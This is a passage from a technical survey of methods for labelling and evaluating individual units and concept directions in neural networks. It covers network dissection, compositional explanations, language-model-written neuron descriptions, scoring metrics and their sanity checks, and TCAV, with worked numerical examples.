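The fixed threshold also limits the scores of large concepts. A unit's mask covers about 5,000 of every million pixels. If a concept covers 100,000 of them, its IoU cannot exceed 5,000/100,000 = 0.05, even when the whole mask lies on the concept. At 125,000 pixels the ceiling is 0.04, and no unit can pass. Colours show this most clearly, because every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names. An average colour therefore covers 9 per cent of the pixels and can score at most about 0.055. The ceiling is higher for labels that only some images have, because the sums leave out the other images and a unit may be active mainly in those that remain.

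Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has, but not how the networks rank. Their best units score well above the cut-off they used, and detectors vary widely in how closely they match their labels. In ResNet-152, a much deeper network than AlexNet, one unit scores 0.293 for trains and another 0.216 for dogs, while the best unit for houses in VGG-16 scores only 0.070.

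### Where detectors appear

In AlexNet, labels for colours and textures dominate the first two convolutional layers, while objects and parts become more common towards the fifth. Bau and colleagues compared architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues added DenseNet, which ranked between ResNet and VGG.

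Both papers connect the ranking with depth, but the number of unique detectors also tends to rise with layer width, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of depth. ResNet-152's last layer has more than 2,000 units and AlexNet's has 256. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG ranked first. They prefer the undivided count because it measures how many different concepts a layer covers. They also tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and found many more unique detectors at nearly the same accuracy, though widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

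Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. The proposed explanation is that a scene consists of several objects, so detecting them helps to recognise it. Broden may favour the scene networks, since one of its main sources is a collection of labelled scenes. But workers in the 2014 study could use any words they liked, and their labels also showed more object units in the scene network.

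Self-supervised training uses tasks whose answers come from the data, such as restoring the colours of a greyed photograph or putting video frames in order. Networks trained this way had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Bau and colleagues note on their project page that none came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels. The colour-restoring network, which received only grey images, had almost no colour detectors. A network trained to write captions had many object detectors. These results fit the hypothesis that units come to represent what the training task requires.

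Batch normalisation, which rescales activations to speed up training, clearly reduced the number of unique detectors in AlexNet, although it slightly raised the network's accuracy on scenes, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Bau and colleagues suggest, as an intuition they did not test separately, that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes of the activation space. Randomly rotating a trained layer also removes most of its detectors. Three networks that started from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors, so chance differences between training runs are an unlikely explanation for the reduction.

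Labels can also change when training continues on a new task. Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on Places, and 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their labels. A unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. Of the 117 units whose labels changed, 96 still responded to a similar shape, texture or colour. A unit labelled "dog" may therefore detect a simpler visual pattern that appears most often in dogs in the training images.

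### Checking the labels with people

Bau and colleagues showed workers 15 photographs for each unit of the scene-trained AlexNet, highlighting the regions that excited the unit most, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. The workers did not know which phrases came from network dissection and which came from people. The percentages cover only "interpretable" units, for which people had already found a description that others accepted.

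| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases judged descriptive | Network dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden having few colour and texture labels. The extended study found a similar weakness at conv5. For texture units there, workers accepted 39 per cent of the automatic labels and 96 per cent of the human phrases, compared with 75 and 90 per cent for object units. Some of the mismatches are understandable, such as a unit that network dissection labelled "chequered" and people had described as "windows".

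The workers saw only the photographs that activated each unit most strongly, so their ratings do not show whether a label also fits photographs that activate the unit more weakly.

### Several units for one concept

Network dissection looks for one unit at a time, but a layer has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complicated scene. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, concluded from this that some concepts must be spread over several channels. For each concept they learned a weight wₖ for every channel, and predicted the concept wherever

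Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] > 0.

The term 1[…] equals 1 where the channel's activation exceeds its network dissection threshold and 0 elsewhere. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one part of Broden and measured the IoU on another, so the extra weights could not raise the score just by fitting the training images.

On AlexNet, the weighted sum did at least as well as the best single channel for 91.6 per cent of concepts in the first layer and 75.7 per cent in the fifth. Most of the exceptions had very few example images or were very small objects. In the fifth layer, average IoU peaked with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

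Some channels also matched several concepts. About 15 per cent of the first layer's channels were the best match for at least 20 concepts each, while other channels were the best match for none. One channel in the fifth layer appeared to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, but the label with the highest IoU would name only one of these animals. Later work still uses both methods for comparison. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), for instance, compares its own concept vectors with the best single channel, the full weighted sum and a sum over 16 channels.

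### Several concepts for one unit

A unit like the one for torsos needs a longer label, such as "sheep OR horse OR cow". In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) search for such formulas, which join Broden's labels with AND, OR and NOT. Trying every formula would take too long, so they use a beam search, which starts with the ten best single labels, extends each with every other label, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

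They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, trained on scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with single labels, as in network dissection, and 0.099 with up to ten labels. One unit that network dissection had labelled "bullring" scored 0.05 with that label and 0.17 with a formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, so "bullring" was misleading.

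La Rosa and colleagues point out that longer formulas can raise the IoU without making the explanation better. Suppose the formula's mask and the unit's mask overlap in I pixels and their union is U pixels. Joining another concept to the formula with OR adds a new pixels that lie inside the unit's mask and b that lie outside it, so the IoU becomes (I + a)/(U + b). This is higher than I/U whenever a/b is higher than I/U. At an IoU of 0.059, an extra concept raises the IoU if about 6 per cent of its new pixels lie in the unit's mask. That is about eleven times the overlap expected by chance, since the unit's mask covers 0.5 per cent of the image area. The added concept is therefore usually related to the unit's activity, but may have little to do with the rest of the formula.

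Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their formulas to see how often this happened. From their own reading of the formulas, they judged that 69 per cent of the units had learned a meaningful combination and that 31 per cent were polysemantic. One of the meaningful units was labelled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Beam search may also miss the best formula, because a concept that is useful only in combination with another can score poorly alone and drop out at the first step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces beam search with a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU, though that formula is still subject to the problem of length.

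The same procedure works on text if the labels describe words. Mu and Andreas examined a network that judges how one sentence relates to another, the same task that Ravichander and colleagues used. Mu and Andreas labelled each pair of sentences with the common words and parts of speech in each sentence and the number of words the two share. One neuron was active mainly when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the answer towards "contradiction". Others responded to verbs such as "sleeping" in the second sentence, where such verbs often indicate contradiction in the training data.

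In the image network, predictions tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated units with a high IoU (a correlation of 0.31), but in the sentence network they tended to be less accurate (−0.60). Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the concepts available. The sentence task requires more than a short rule about words, so a neuron that such a rule describes well is probably following a shortcut. A high IoU therefore shows that a unit matches the chosen concepts well, but those concepts may not be a sound basis for the answer.

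### Activations below the threshold

None of these scores measures how a unit behaves at the other 99.5 per cent of positions. Fong and Vedaldi measured the IoU separately for each image with a dog and found that the best single channel for "dog" scored 0 on many of them, often because it never reached its threshold. They recommend showing examples from the whole range of scores instead of only the best. When they did so for dogs and aeroplanes, the masks from the weighted sums were informative for most examples, but those from single channels made sense only near the top of the range.

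La Rosa and colleagues extend the search for formulas to weaker activations. Their method groups a unit's non-zero activations into clusters, from weak to strong, and finds the best formula for each cluster. This replaces the condition "at least Tₖ" in step 3 of network dissection with "between τ₁ and τ₂". In preliminary tests, moving the threshold changed which kinds of label units received, and the network appeared to use several ranges of activation in its decisions. A layer that looks hard to interpret at the top 0.5 per cent of activations may therefore be easier at lower values, and vice versa.

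They also propose a test for labels that name something which often appears alongside what the unit responds to, such as "sky" for a unit that responds to aeroplanes. The test hides everything except the labelled region and checks whether the activations there stay the same. If a "sky" unit stops responding when only the sky is visible, the label is probably wrong.

### When the measures disagree

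Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures of selectivity to the same units in AlexNet, using about 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. One unit in its first fully connected layer gave these results for the Monarch butterfly:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Butterflies among the 60 most exciting images | 98% |
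| Difference between the average activations for butterflies and for other images, divided by their sum | 0.92 |
| Butterflies above the threshold that selects those 60 images | 5% |
| Other images among all those above the threshold that best separates the two groups | about 99% |

Butterflies make up 59 of the unit's top 60 images, so it counts as a butterfly detector under the 75 per cent rule of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues. But those 59 are a small share of the 1,241 butterflies, and 72 butterflies do not activate the unit at all. The second measure is high because it compares averages. Thousands of images without butterflies also activate the unit, but most do not, which keeps their average low.

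Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, though they accept that this depends partly on how a detector is defined. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a unit should respond to more than half the images in a class, and most of the images it responds to should belong to that class. The second condition is hard to meet for a rare class. There were about 580 other photographs for every butterfly, so a unit fails if it responds to even 0.2 per cent of them. This imbalance partly explains the 99 per cent in the table. The 5 per cent is stronger evidence against calling the unit a detector, because it concerns only butterflies and so is unaffected by the imbalance.

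Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest network dissection scores for "bus" in three other networks. None reached a precision of 75 per cent, and one had no buses among the 60 images that activated it most. This comparison is less direct because network dissection measures how much a unit's mask overlaps buses in Broden, whereas they counted ImageNet photographs by their single class label. A photograph of a street with a bus may have a different label, in which case a correct response to the bus would count as an error. Still, the result shows that an IoU above 0.04 does not make a unit a reliable indicator that a picture is of a bus.

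People's judgements also vary with the question. Gale and colleagues made 100 synthetic images for each unit and asked people whether these had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of people answered yes for only 4.3 per cent of conv5 units, compared with 59.3 per cent of the class units in the output layer. Bau and colleagues counted 194 of 256 conv5 units as interpretable, but they used a network trained on scenes, showed real photographs and accepted colours and textures as answers.

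### Missing labels and newer networks

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Broden lacks labels for some of the concepts that units match. For example, Mu and Andreas found a unit whose formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Judging from the images, it appeared to respond to vertical rails, which Broden does not label. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses segmentation models to mark the regions that match a phrase, so the analyst is no longer limited to what annotators have labelled. The accuracy of the marks then depends on the segmentation model. Other methods describe units in free text without marked regions.

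*CoSy* (2024) notes that network dissection and compositional explanations need marked regions and mainly suit convolutional units, whose maps have a position for each part of the image. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts network dissection to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, by arranging the activations for the image patches in a grid to form a map.

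This assumes that an activation at a patch reflects what the patch shows. Evidence suggests that this is roughly true for AlexNet. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues covered small squares of each image in turn and found that units in the last pooling layer depended on regions about 72 pixels wide, although the architecture allowed regions 195 pixels wide. In a transformer, every patch can receive information from the whole image at each layer, so a high activation at one patch may reflect something elsewhere in the image.

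Single units may also be a poor choice in these networks. *CE-FAM* (2025) reports that the images that most strongly activated individual neurons of ViT-B/16 had no consistent meaning, and argues for combining several activation maps instead.

Researchers now also use the IoU score to evaluate directions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learned 512 directions in ResNet-18 without concept labels, then applied network dissection with the original cut-off of 0.04. It found 407 detectors for 269 concepts, including 165 scenes, 66 objects and only one colour. Scene labels in Broden average 38 images each, so many of these matches probably rest on few photographs.

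## Written descriptions of units and how they are scored

Free text can name things that no label set contains. One unit in a scene classifier responds to patches of grass only when animals are nearby, and network dissection could at best label it "grass". *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) used this unit to introduce MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit instead of choosing a label. Later methods replaced MILAN's purpose-built captioner with large pretrained models. These models can write a fluent phrase for any unit, so the evidence for each method depends on how researchers score its phrases.

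### A captioner trained on highlighted regions

MILAN starts from the 15 images that activate a unit most and highlights the regions where the activation is highest. To learn how people describe such sets of regions, Hernandez and colleagues collected about 60,000 descriptions, three for each of 20,000 units in seven vision models. They trained two models on them. A captioner estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions E with the phrase d. A language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use that phrase for any unit at all. MILAN then picks the phrase with the highest value of

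log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost anything. Suppose the captioner gives "similar colours" a probability of 0.05 and "grass near animals" 0.02, and people use the first phrase for 2 per cent of all units and the second for 0.01 per cent. The captioner alone would choose "similar colours". With λ = 0.2, the value Hernandez and colleagues used, the phrases score −2.21 and −2.07 respectively, so MILAN chooses "grass near animals". A larger λ also discourages ordinary words such as "the" and makes the phrases clumsy.

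Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks they had left out of its training. They compared its phrases with people's descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38, the captioner alone 0.34, network dissection 0.24 and compositional explanations 0.01. Some of MILAN's phrases were wrong, such as "noodle dishes" for brass instruments, and others described the surroundings instead of the highlighted regions. They presented these scores as a check on the two trained models, not as evidence that MILAN is reliable.

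*DeViL* (2023), a later captioning method, averaged 0.382 on the same collection of descriptions, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. Both scores measure agreement with descriptions written by people who saw only the 15 images that activated each unit most strongly.

### Matching activations to image-text similarities

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) describes a unit using CLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into vectors so that an image lies close to phrases that describe it. The analyst supplies a set of images and a list of words, and CLIP computes the similarity between each word and each image. The method returns the word whose similarities best match the unit's activations across the images, with most weight on the images that activate the unit most. It needs neither marked regions nor a collection of human descriptions.

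According to *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), the list holds the 20,000 most common English words by default. Broden has far fewer labels, but the answer still has to be on the list, and an error in CLIP's similarities can lead to the wrong word.

### Language models that read examples and run experiments

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and GPT-4 proposed a description such as "years, specifically four-digit years". They published descriptions for about 300,000 neurons. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) called this the largest effort of its kind at the time in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) works similarly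 for vision models. One model captions parts of the images that most strongly activate a unit, and a language model summarises the captions.

If a unit's top examples all show cats in cartons, either the cat or the carton may be activating it. MAIA (2024) gives a language model tools to investigate this. The model can look up images that strongly activate the unit, generate new ones and edit existing ones, so it could test an empty carton and a cat on a sofa before writing a description.

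MAIA is expensive and sometimes fails to finish. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid about $65 to describe 100 units of ResNet-50 and $116 to describe 100 units of a vision transformer. After the first run, about 10 of the ResNet-50 units and about 20 of the transformer units had no description. The openly available models they tried in place of GPT-4o could not use the tools properly.

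### Three ways to score a description

Simulation tests whether someone who has only the description can predict the unit's activations. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as the simulator. For vision models, researchers often use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and take the similarity between the description and each image as the prediction. The score is the correlation between the predictions c and the real activations a,

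r = average of (a − μₐ)(c − μ꜀) / (σₐσ꜀),

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 when the two have no linear relation.

*CoSy* scores a unit's description by using a text-to-image model to generate pictures from it. The network processes these pictures along with ordinary photographs, which serve as a control. One score, the AUC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. The other, the mean activation difference, is the average activation on the generated pictures minus the average on the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. The method works for any phrase that the image generator can draw.

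Classification scoring treats the description as a prediction that the unit fires on every input that fits the description and on no others. Recall is the share of firings that the description covers, and precision is the share of fitting inputs on which the unit fires. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The IoU used in network dissection also combines precision and recall, usually pixel by pixel.

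These scores can disagree sharply about the same description. Suppose a set of 10,000 photographs includes 1,000 of dogs, 50 of which are poodles, and 3,000 of other animals. A unit's activation is 10 on poodles, 5 on other dogs and 0 on everything else. The 15 photographs that activate it most all show poodles, and generated pictures activate it just as photographs do.

| Description | Photographs that fit | Top 15 that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU | Mean activation difference | Correlation |
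|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | 50 | 15 | 5% | 100% | 0.05 | 5.88 | 0.42 |
| dog | 1,000 | 15 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 2.93 | 0.98 |
| animal | 4,000 | 15 | 100% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

"Poodle" fits every top example but misses 950 of the 1,000 firings. People who see only the top 15 examples have no reason to reject any of the three descriptions. "Poodle" and "dog" have the same precision, and "dog" and "animal" have the same recall. The mean activation difference is highest for "poodle" because poodles activate the unit most strongly. "Poodle" therefore correctly describes what the unit responds to most strongly, but it is nearly useless for predicting when the unit fires.

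### Sanity checks for the scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) turned these two kinds of error into tests. They took a description that suits a unit and labelled the inputs that fit it. The first test deletes half of these labels at random, which makes the description too narrow, like "poodle". The second adds wrong labels at random until twice as many inputs are labelled, which makes it too broad, like "animal". A sound score should fall in both tests. They applied the tests to 18 scores, using units from vision and language models as well as simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90 per cent of units in every test.

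The five scores that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. The table shows the results on real units for two of these and for several common scores that failed.

| Score | Units whose score falls when half the labels go | Units whose score falls when wrong labels are added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
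| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| AUC as in *CoSy* | 53% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs only | 88% | 60% |

Most failures come from rare concepts. If a unit fires on 10 of 100,000 images, wrongly labelling ten more images with the concept reduces the accuracy of a perfect description only from 100 to 99.99 per cent, but reduces its IoU from 1 to 0.5. Deleting five of the ten correct labels hardly changes the mean activation difference, because the unit still fires on every image that keeps its label.

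Scores based on generated pictures have a related problem. The analyst knows that the pictures generated for "poodle" fit the description, but doesn't know which of the other inputs that activate the unit also fit it, so the score cannot count how often the unit fires on inputs that aren't poodles. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on generation scores alone. They also describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, cosine similarity passes both tests but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

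They then checked the scores on units whose concept is known, such as the class units in a classifier's output layer. A score should rate correct descriptions of these units higher than incorrect ones. Correlation did this best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Recall reached 0.67, and correlation computed on top and random inputs reached 0.66.

### Testing GPT-4's descriptions of neurons

Bills and colleagues scored each description with a correlation over ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 per cent, scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions of 300 of these neurons for precision and recall. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for words that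 activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent valid, and excluded the faulty ones.

Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50 and average F1 0.56. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". Randomly pairing descriptions with neurons gave an F1 of 0. But within this top group, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate, as the correlation between the GPT-4 score and F1 was −0.1.

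A poor description can score so well because random passages rarely contain the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", so that half of what the description covers is wrong. If "2001" occurs in 0.1 per cent of passages, the chance that at least one of five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent, so the error will almost never affect the score. The early GPT-4 scores, even when high, are therefore poor evidence that a description is accurate.

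Huang and colleagues also found that many descriptions were too vague to test strictly. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30 per cent of the published descriptions contain the words "related to".

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the network uses neurons as their descriptions suggest, by copying the neurons' activations from one run into another. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by descriptions that mentioned numbers had more effect, but still much less than neurons chosen directly by how well their activations matched the relevant words.

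### Asking people about more than the top examples

People can judge whether a description fits an image without relying on a model, but calculating a correlation over all images requires many judgements. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that three ratings for every image in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 for a single description. They reduced this to $0.72 in their crowd-sourcing study.

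Rating a small random sample does not work because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 images has a 91 per cent chance of containing none of them. Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling. They used SigLIP to estimate how well each image fits the description, and sampled more heavily from images on which this estimate and the unit's activation are both far from average. To correct for the uneven sampling, an image that is 100 times more likely to be drawn than under uniform sampling counts for a hundredth as much. This matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

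Their second saving, about fivefold, came from how they combined ratings. Raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If a concept appears in 1 per cent of images and two raters both report it, Bayes' rule gives only a 31 per cent probability that it is present, whereas averaging the two ratings would treat it as certain. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the fixed 1 per cent with SigLIP's estimate for each image.

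They used 90 images and two raters per description to compare five methods on 100 units each from the last layers of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. One was Linear Explanations, a 2024 method by the developers of CLIP-Dissect, which describes a unit as a weighted sum such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat and fits the weights to the whole range of activations. In this study, it could use only one concept per unit. Another was INVERT (2023), which chooses the class label that best separates strong from weak activations. The average correlations were:

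| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| DnD | 0.120 |

MAIA and DnD, the two methods built on large language models, did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these two methods focus on the top examples, which makes their descriptions too specific, and that the quality of their descriptions varies more from unit to unit.

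Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than it looks in the table, because this version of the method learned its concepts from SigLIP, which also affected how the study combined ratings. With the fixed 1 per cent instead of SigLIP's estimates, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but only by 0.02 and 0.03, with standard errors between 0.01 and 0.02.

In an automated comparison run before the study, with SigLIP as the simulator, MILAN's average correlation on ResNet-50 was 0.092 and network dissection's was 0.124. MILAN had ranked above network dissection in 2022. It had learned to imitate people's descriptions of the images that most activate each unit, whereas this test covered all the images.

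### LINE: proposing and testing descriptions in a loop

Two methods from April 2026 address different weaknesses in this approach. LINE tries to find descriptions that are missing from a fixed list. It needs only the unit's activations, without access to the network's weights or gradients, and proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the 1,000 ImageNet class names by the unit's average activation on real photographs of each class. Put the best five and five random ones on a scoreboard, and score each by the average activation on generated pictures.
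2. Give the scoreboard to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which proposes a new concept.
3. Generate five pictures of the concept with the image generator SDXL, and add the concept and the unit's average activation on the pictures to the scoreboard.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times. Then ask the language model to summarise the three best concepts in one more proposal, score that too, and return the concept with the highest score.

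For one unit in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the initial scoreboard had "pool table" at 0.88 and "dumbbell" at 0.72. The language model's second proposal, "flat surface", scored 0.11, but its third, "weightlifting", scored 1.46 and remained the highest. The next seven proposals stayed close to weights and bars, and the final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. The unit may also respond to pool tables for some other reason, and Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss a second concept in a polysemantic unit.

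They tested LINE on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a scene dataset, and on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv3. These are the averages over 100 units from each of the six networks:

| Method | AUC | Mean activation difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with a different image generator | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
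| LINE's best initial concept only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE scores clearly higher on *CoSy*'s two measures than INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, which had been among the best methods. Part of the gain comes from LINE and the test both using SDXL to generate pictures, but LINE stays ahead when it searches with pictures from another model, FLUX. The correlation involves no generated pictures, so it is a better test of the loop itself. Ten rounds of proposals raise it only from 0.045 to 0.047, and on three of the six networks the best initial concept does better than the final answer. The loop is designed to find the highest average activation on generated pictures, so it mostly improves the scores that reward this, like the preference for "poodle".

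Correlations from different studies are not comparable. CLIP-Dissect scores about 0.03 in Zaigrajew and colleagues' test and 0.19 in the automated comparison before the crowd-sourcing study, even though both used SigLIP as the simulator and tested very similar units of ResNet-50.

LINE also depends on what its image generator can produce. The generator made poor pictures for abstract proposals such as "weighted axis", and Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar problems with medical and satellite images.

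### Contrastive Semantic Projection: comparing with near misses

The other method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), addresses the problem of the cat in the carton without new experiments on the network. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) takes the 30 images that activate a unit most and uses CLIP to pair each with the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. For a carton unit, a cat in a carton is likely to be paired with a cat somewhere else.

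The pairs serve two purposes. First, a model that can read images sees a grid of exciting images and a grid of their partners, and proposes labels for what only the first grid shows. These join a list of ImageNet class names. Second, CSP subtracts from each exciting image's CLIP vector p what it shares with its partner's vector n:

v = p − γ(p · n)n.

It adds up the results for all pairs, weighted by the unit's activation, and picks the label whose vector best matches the sum. Suppose "carton" is the direction (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1). An image of a cat in a carton has the vector p = (0.6, 0.8), so "cat" matches it better. The paired image shows only a cat and has the vector n = (0, 1). With γ = 0.5, the result is v = (0.6, 0.4), which "carton" matches better. With γ = 1, the cat component of v is zero.

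Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 units in each of four models: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP model. With the contrastive labels on the list and γ = 1, pictures generated from CSP's labels activated the units to 45 per cent of their maximum on average, compared with 43 per cent for CLIP-Dissect and 40 per cent for Linear Explanations. The AUC was 0.90 for CSP and 0.88 for the other two. On correlation with real images, Linear Explanations led with 0.283, ahead of CSP with 0.257 and CLIP-Dissect with 0.251. This agrees with the crowd-sourcing study, where the method that fits the whole range of activations also came first. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not compare LINE with Linear Explanations, so LINE's lead has not been tested against the method that did best on correlation.

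The subtraction worked as intended for a unit whose top images nearly all showed spiders. Other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The partners contained spiders and insects but no webs, and CSP chose "spider web", which activated the unit much more strongly. In another case, the subtraction removed too much. The partners of a unit's elephant images showed other animals in the same habitat, so CSP subtracted much of what they shared with the elephants and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

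The risk grows when all the images look alike. In a model for skin lesions, the average CLIP similarity between the two sets was 0.96. With the eight diagnostic classes as the only labels, full subtraction reduced CSP's correlation to 0.12, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. With γ = 0.5 and the contrastive labels added, CSP reached 0.25, the best result in that test.

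## Concept directions learned from examples

To build a concept activation vector (CAV), the analyst chooses a concept and looks for a direction in a layer that fits it, whereas in network dissection and written descriptions the starting point is a unit. The direction can combine many units, so the method can find a concept such as grass in the network with units P and Q, where no single unit is selective for it. Kim and colleagues also measure how a class score changes along the direction, which gives some evidence about whether the network uses the concept, not just whether the concept can be decoded from the layer.

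### From two sets of pictures to a direction

An analyst who wants to know whether a "zebra" score depends on stripes takes four steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures as counterexamples.
2. Run the trained network on both sets and record the activations f(x) in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It learns a weight for every unit and an offset b, and assigns a picture to the striped set if w · f(x) + b > 0.
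4. Scale the weight vector w to length 1. The result, v, is the CAV for "striped" in that layer.

The points where w · f(x) + b = 0 form the classifier's boundary, which is a line in a layer with two units and a plane in a layer with three. The CAV is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

The vector reflects everything that sets the concept pictures apart from the random ones. To check what a vector had captured, Kim and colleagues ranked new pictures by the cosine similarity between v and f(x). This is v · f(x) divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the pictures of CEOs contained suits and ties.

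### The TCAV score

The later layers of the network compute the class score from the activations in the chosen layer. If h is the function they compute, its gradient ∇h has one number for every unit, the rate at which the class score rises as that unit's activation rises. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept on picture x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move along the CAV. The TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's pictures for which S is above 0.

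Suppose a layer has two units, the CAV for "striped" is v = (0.8, 0.6), and the analyst has four photographs of zebras:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | 1.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Their size doesn't affect the score, so photographs 2 and 4 count equally even though the sensitivity on photograph 4 is twelve times as large. If S on photograph 3 were −20 instead of −0.2, the average sensitivity would fall from 0.475 to −4.475, but the TCAV score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure could take size into account.

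The TCAV score can distinguish the cow classifiers that no measurement of selectivity or decodability could. In the space of units A and B, the direction for grass is (0, 1). The classifier with the score 2A has the gradient (2, 0), so S is 0 on every photograph and the TCAV score is 0. The classifier with the score 2A + B has the gradient (2, 1), so S is 1 on every photograph and the TCAV score is 1. But a classifier with the score 2A + 0.001B also gets a TCAV score of 1, although grass hardly affects its output.

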